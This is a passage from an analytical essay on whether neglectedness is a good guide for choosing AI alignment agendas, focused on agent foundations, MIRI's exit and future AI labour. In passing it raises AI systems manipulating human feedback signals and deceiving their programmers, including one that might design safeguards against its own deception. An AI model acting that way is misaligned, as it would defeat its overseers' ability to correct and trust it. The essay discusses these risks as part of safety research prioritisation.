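The post's author disputed some of this evidence. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each doubling adds so many more transistors that the number added per researcher per year is 58,000 times higher. Returns have therefore diminished when measured in doublings but not when measured in transistors. The author also thought the political evidence did not show diminishing returns, because a vote is decided by a threshold.

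The argument from ceilings seems the strongest on the list, but it mostly concerns large fields, and the commenter allows that returns may increase before they diminish. None of the listed arguments answers the informed-actors model, which already assumes diminishing returns and in which headcount can still be uninformative to a newcomer. The two sides disagree less on this point than it appears, since the commenter agreed that it would be best to choose causes that are neglected for reasons other than their impact.

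Even if returns always diminished, headcount would not be enough to tell how far they had fallen. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that curves of diminishing returns differ in both scale and shape. Ten people may have taken all the good opportunities in a narrow problem and almost none in a broad one. The shape can matter as much as the scale. If ten times as many people achieve about three times as much, marginal impact is inversely proportional to the square root of headcount. Marginal impact is then only about three times higher on a problem with a tenth as many people, even when the difference in headcount is not evidence about the problems' merit.

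### How much tractability varies

Neglectedness matters more if problems are about equally tractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, starts with a baseline problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if the resources spent on it double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The post argues that with that much effort, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling, and people rarely find such problems that are also large and neglected. So the tractability of most problems worth considering should vary by no more than a factor of 100, or perhaps 1,000.

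The 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness covers six orders of magnitude, so a difference in headcount between causes can easily be larger than any plausible difference in tractability. Within alignment, the gap in headcount is only fivefold to fifteenfold, so tractability could differ by more than that and still stay within its hundredfold range.

The argument for neglectedness assumes logarithmic returns, which may seem wrong for problems where work has value only once every part is solved. A nearly aligned superintelligence might still be fatal, just as a nearly finished vaccine protects nobody. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, each hour contributes equally to the solution, so returns don't diminish.

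The best reply is that nobody knows in advance how much work a problem will take. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, its author suggests a model in which the difficulty could be anywhere across many orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the work is about equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. For example, if the work required is between 10 and 10 million person-years, there are about 20 doublings in that range and each has a 5% chance. Expected returns are then logarithmic even though the payoff comes all at once.

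Success might also require several agendas to work, in which case the argument tends to favour the one least likely to succeed. Suppose alignment needs both interpretability and a theory of agency, and their chances of success are independent, currently 60% and 10%. Raising the theory's chance by one percentage point raises the chance that both succeed by 0.6 points, while the same increase for interpretability raises it by only 0.1 points.

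Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for someone who knows little about a problem. Some evidence for them comes from mathematics, where mathematicians prove a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year while their number grows roughly exponentially. A commenter on the post calls the assumption "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the COVID vaccine as a case where people had more information. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

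The range argument also assumes that the problem has a solution and that somebody has a plan of attack. Physicists neglect teleportation because the laws of physics may forbid it and, even if they don't, nobody knows where to begin. An alignment agenda could fail on either count. According to another commenter, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described his organisation's view of AI risk in 2022 as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem", which is close to saying that nobody has a plan.

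For research that may fail entirely, expected tractability has to include the chance that the approach can work at all. If that chance is 1%, and each doubling would solve 10% of the problem if the approach can work, a doubling would solve 0.1% in expectation, which is a hundred times below the baseline and already outside the range. If someone gives interpretability an even chance of ever working and agent foundations less than one chance in thirty, that difference cancels the whole fifteenfold gap, provided the two are otherwise equal.

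People disagree about how low such an estimate can reasonably go. The post argues that a school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it should usually still expect more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, because some trick might turn up. A commenter replied that a student who had tried every tool they knew, and could not learn new ones, could reasonably go below 1%. Researchers can learn new tools, which favours the higher figure, but past failures should still lower the estimate somewhat. Most people who assign agent foundations a very low chance are probably relying on an argument that its theories won't apply to real AI systems, and someone using the range argument can only respond by asking how sure they are.

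### Judging the work directly

Some effective altruists would drop neglectedness altogether. If a researcher can estimate how much of a problem one more person would solve now, multiplying that by the problem's importance gives the marginal impact, and knowing how many people already work on it adds nothing. The standard method replaces that one hard question with two, how much doubling the workforce would achieve and how large the workforce is. Critics also complain that people now use "it's not neglected" as an excuse for not looking into a problem. They point to US political campaigning, a crowded field where groups connected to effective altruism still found better ways to test messages than the incumbents used.

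Defenders answer that the message-testing was a neglected part of a crowded field, so the example supports the criterion if people apply it narrowly enough. They also find the doubling question easier to answer when a problem is large and vague. Few people know what share of AI safety $1,000 would solve, but many will guess what twice as many researchers could do. Headcount also helps people judge whether someone else would do the work anyway. These are good reasons to use neglectedness for a first pass over many agendas. But the critics seem right that the field's total headcount adds little for a researcher who has read an agenda's open problems and knows which ones nobody has tried.

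Importance, neglectedness and tractability are the same for everyone, so they also leave out the skill and interest of the person choosing. This matters because a few unusually suited people often produce much of a field's progress. 80,000 Hours does treat personal fit as a separate consideration, and allows it to change the comparison between two causes by up to a factor of 100. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* doubts that fit can vary more than that. The commenter adds that being far better than other people in a field matters less than how much better the person would be in that field than in another.

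Much smaller differences could decide a choice within alignment. If half of the fifteenfold gap reflects merit, one more person in agent foundations has 3.9 times the impact of one more in interpretability. An interpretability engineer who would be a fifth as productive at mathematical theory would then have more impact by staying in interpretability. Someone with the physics background Wentworth hopes for might reasonably move to agent foundations even if the two fields had equal headcounts.

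Progress on a research agenda can also do harm. One critic of AE Studio's list proposed scoring each agenda on the risk that success would make things worse, in addition to the usual three factors. One item that raised concern was training AI systems on feedback read directly from people's brains, which might teach a system to manipulate the signal instead of helping the person. The critic also had doubts about interpretability, so the worry extends to work that isn't neglected. Critch's low helpfulness score for agent foundations reflected a similar concern.

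Importance can include the risk of harm if it means expected good minus expected harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that solving a problem would do as much harm as it would otherwise do good. Its expected value falls to 40% of what it would be without that risk, and a tenfold advantage from neglect shrinks to fourfold. If the chance of harm is 60%, the expected value is negative. Dividing by the number of people in the field then means that one more person does ten times as much expected harm in a field of 10 as in an equally dangerous field of 100. People may have avoided such a field because they saw the danger.

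## Why agent foundations has few researchers, and whether AI will do the work later

Agent foundations is a good test of these arguments because the organisation that did most to create the field has closed its agent foundations team. If the people who knew the area best left because they had reached a dead end, a newcomer should not treat the small number of researchers as an opportunity.

### Why MIRI left

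MIRI began in 2000 as an attempt to speed up smarter-than-human AI, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main focus.

Soares and Fallenstein set out the research plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They asked how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. They also asked what would make an agent accept correction from its programmers, a property called corrigibility. The name "agent foundations"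 came later and was meant to distinguish this agenda from a second one, according to a 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

Neglectedness was one of the reasons for choosing these topics. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "uncrowded" problems, and they left out program verification, which they considered crucial for reliable software, mainly because a lively community was already studying it. The field started with few researchers partly because its founders had looked for problems that few people were studying, so its small size at the start isn't evidence for or against its merit, though the later departures of researchers are more informative.

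From 2017 to 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". It kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. A shortage of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

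MIRI's stated reason for leaving agent foundations was slow progress, and two of its own estimates show how large the shortfall looked. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. Soares had guessed in 2022 that the theory he wanted would take about a century at the current pace. To finish before artificial general intelligence arrived, the work would have to go about eleven times faster. Someone who expects to have 30 years would need it to go only about three times faster, and so has less to learn from MIRI's exit.

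MIRI's leaders may also have thought the problem was too hard. Bourgon reports that Soares and Yudkowsky do not think humanity should attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and would rather people first found ways to enhance human intelligence. If they are right, researchers of ordinary human ability would not solve the problem even with a few more decades.

But both judgements cover technical alignment as a whole. By December 2024, MIRI believed that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It moved its effort into policy and communications, and did not recommend interpretability instead. This move is therefore a reason to doubt that any technical agenda will succeed in time, but only a weak reason to rank agent foundations below the crowded ones. *My research agenda in agent foundations* also takes the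 view that one more person would do more good slowing AI down, but its author stays in the field because they are best at theory.

Not everyone who left MIRI gave up on agent foundations. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, that he had been out of a job for over a month and that he had no funding yet. He set up a page for small donations. That November, in *Seeking Collaborators*, he was recruiting collaborators for a project that nobody was paying him to do. At least some of the shortage of researchers after 2024 reflects a shortage of money. This doesn't show that the work is good, since funders may have had sound reasons to refuse, and Open Philanthropy had expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research years earlier.

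In the informed-actors model, newcomers learn the most from a departure when the people leaving know the field well, and few people knew agent foundations better than Soares and Yudkowsky. Wentworth's selection model, however, predicts that able people will leave an important problem once they see how hard it is. The slow progress is consistent with both models, but they have different implications for whether someone else should try.

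### What remains of the field

Defenders of mathematical safety research think short timelines are not yet a good reason to abandon it. They argue that nobody knows how long is left, that short timelines make every approach less likely to work, and that governments might give researchers more time. Even if current methods align the first general AI systems, those methods may stop working on systems far more intelligent than people, and somebody would then need the theory. The defenders add that mathematicians are often not well suited to machine-learning research, so moving them into theory takes little away from the crowded areas. This last point matters most for choosing between agendas, because the alternative to theory for such a mathematician is a mediocre career in interpretability.

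Defenders of foundational research also make a less convincing historical argument, that machine-learning researchers now study problems, such as deception, that foundational research identified years earlier. Critics answered that those early warnings came from conceptual arguments and involved little mathematics. The defenders replied that people called all of this work "mathematical" at the time. That may be true, but the history is a better argument for thinking ahead in general than for proving theorems about agents.

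People also disagree about whether researchers in the field could tell if they were wrong. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his research. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks the field needs to understand the information it already has rather than gather more data. He compares it to the theory of computation, which needed somebody to think of a computing machine but few experiments after that. A self-described outsider replied that theories can be tested on humans and current AI models, that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Another commenter defended Altair with examples of concepts that began in thought experiments or mathematics, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The outsider answered that scientists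 then checked such ideas against observation.

The outsider seems right about this. A field can begin without experiments, but it needs some way of discarding bad definitions, and proofs alone don't provide one. There is a small sign that ideas in agent foundations can be tested against evidence. One researcher used Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction from 1964, to predict that language models would do reasonably well at continuing the output of randomly chosen programs without any training for the task. They apparently do, though the researcher calls the connection to agent foundations very loose.

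Some researchers in the field would narrow its ambitions. *We are confused about agency* takes its title from a slogan common among agent foundations researchers, and its author is about 65% confident that the slogan is wrong. In the author's view, economics, decision theory, learning theory and other fields already supply most of the necessary concepts, and agency resembles biological life in having some common principles and many different mechanisms. The author would work on specific confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. Others replied that flaws in an existing theory usually mean a better one can be found, and that a biologist before Darwin could also have claimed to have most of the concepts. Nobody in the exchange could show that a neat theory of realistic, limited agents exists. If it doesn't, the narrower programme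 is more tractable and loses little.

The field has continued to produce work since MIRI left, on a small scale:

- Demski spent part of 2025 working with four mentees. Two of them became co-authors of his paper on trust, which he had drafted in 2024, as he explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update*.
- He has since been studying trust between "logical inductors", idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. In MATS's profile of Demski, one inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for AI progress, and the question is when one should trust the other.
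- Sam Eisenstat developed condensation, a mathematical theory of concepts.
- In summer 2026 a research fellowship produced a technical result about randomised programs, as part of a programme on how Solomonoff induction copes with novel events. Cole Wyeth formulated the problem.

These results are about idealised reasoners, and developers cannot yet use any of them to train a safer model. That is roughly what one would expect from a handful of people with little money, so we cannot tell from the lack of practical results whether the problem is hard or underfunded.

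If somebody used a theoretical definition of corrigibility to correctly predict how a trained model would respond to correction, in a case where researchers without the definition predicted wrongly, that would show that agent foundations had so few researchers for a bad reason. If twenty well-suited researchers had secure funding for five years and produced no such prediction, it would be fair to conclude that people had stayed away for a good reason.

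### Counting work that has not happened yet

Even a tractable field might not need people now if others will do the work later. Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates this from the argument about diminishing returns. An area's neglect is also taken as evidence that others are unlikely to do the same work in future, but the number of people working on it today may predict this poorly. One forum writer compares the mistake to parents paying for a distant descendant's education instead of their daughter's because nobody is paying for the descendant's yet.

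In 2017, Oesterheld discussed potential future contributions as one of the complications in assessing neglectedness. People use "neglectedness" to mean that more resources would fund promising work, that they care about a cause more than society does, or that few people are working on it. Oesterheld argued that the last two matter only as proxies for whether promising work remains. He explained that future contributions belong in the assessment because they can use up promising opportunities just as past work can.

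AI makes this a much larger correction. Strawberry Calm, in *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, argues that the total effort on a problem should include everything that others would eventually put in, above all work by AI systems. Infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite value, is neglected today, but may not be worth working on if AI systems will solve it later. Strawberry Calm lists four features that make a problem unsafe to postpone. Agent foundations plausibly has all four, though none of them for certain:

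| Feature | Why postponing fails | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitivity | The deadline comes before the AI labour, as with tests due before a model's release | Yes, if developers need the theory before they build superintelligence |
| Capability-sensitivity | People need the solution in order to use AI labour safely, as may be true of monitoring a model's written reasoning | Yes, if trusting AI researchers requires the theory |
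| AI-intractability | AI systems can't do the task, or people can't trust them with it | Depends on whether the field needs proofs or definitions |
| Unattractiveness | Nobody assigns AI systems to the problem, because it is obscure, low-status or unprofitable | Likely, since companies have little commercial use for the results |

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on these answers. Suppose people will do *H* person-years of work on an agenda before some deadline, and there is a probability *q* that AI systems will add the equivalent of *A* person-years in time. If returns are logarithmic, the expected value of one more person-year is proportional to

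(1 − q) ÷ H + q ÷ (H + A).

Five years of work at McAleese's headcounts comes to 40 person-years in agent foundations and 610 in interpretability. The table below is based on the assumptions that the agendas are equally important and tractable, that AI labour would do the equivalent of 10,000 person-years of work in either, and that past work can be ignored.

| Chance of AI labour in agent foundations | Chance of AI labour in interpretability | Value of a person-year in agent foundations relative to interpretability |
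|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15 |
| 50% | 50% | 14 |
| 90% | 50% | 3 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 90% | 50 |

AI labour changes the comparison between the two fields mainly if it is more likely to reach one than the other. If it is equally likely to reach both, the comparison hardly changes, because most of the value of human work lies in the cases where AI labour doesn't arrive. On this model, AI tools that only make each researcher more productive make no difference, because multiplying everyone's output by the same factor adds a fixed amount of progress and doesn't change the value of adding another researcher.

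### Theorems and definitions

AI systems can now prove very hard theorems. If agent foundations consisted of a list of conjectures to prove, researchers would have good reason to leave the proofs to AI.

But agent foundations seems to lack definitions more than proofs, and nobody has an automatic test for a proposed definition of agency. Many of the open problems in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda are to state something formally, such as the exact problem an agent faces when it has to learn about a world that it is part of. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't dictate the next move. Poe lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves, and a better theorem-prover would not have given it to him. Claude Shannon described ideal chess in those terms in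 1950, which gave programmers a standard for judging practical shortcuts.

Some of the agenda's problems are closer to conjectures, such as whether a utility function can make an agent switch its preferences on demand without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch. Proofs also help people find definitions, because they can show that a proposed definition implies something absurd. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski describes working this way with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. Demski has Anthropic's model Claude check the results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, and thinks there is "a somewhat good chance" that they are real. Lean can confirm that a theorem about inductors follows from its assumptions, but not that inductors are a good model of human or AI progress. Faster proofs should let theorists try more definitions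 in a year, which makes a theorist with good judgement more productive but doesn't replace one.

Soares and Fallenstein foresaw the proposal to leave the work to AI, and chose topics that they thought people could not safely delegate. They thought that an AI system with reasons to deceive its programmers should not design the safeguards against deception, and that handing over a task before understanding it was risky. For example, people who understand probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning, but without the theory they could ask only for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would struggle to judge the answer.

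This argument is weaker than it was for proofs, because a computer can check a Lean proof no matter who or what wrote it, provided a person has checked that the statement means what it should. It still applies to definitions, where somebody has to judge whether the formal version captures what people care about. Proofs about a subtly wrong definition of corrigibility could pass every check. The argument does allow some of agent foundations to be left for later. Soares and Fallenstein accept that people could delegate parts of the problem to early smarter-than-human systems if they could trust the research enough, and evaluations or interpretability might provide some of that trust. If the theory will take a century, the need for it is instead an argument for slowing AI down, which is the conclusion MIRI reached.

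A blind comparison could settle whether to leave the definitions to AI. A theorist who had found a good definition but not published it could give an AI system only the informal problem, and specialists could then compare the two definitions without knowing which was the AI's. If AI systems regularly matched the theorists, and specialists later found no hidden flaws in the AI definitions, the case for training more theorists now would be weak. The shortage of theorists would still matter if the systems could only prove theorems about definitions that people had supplied.
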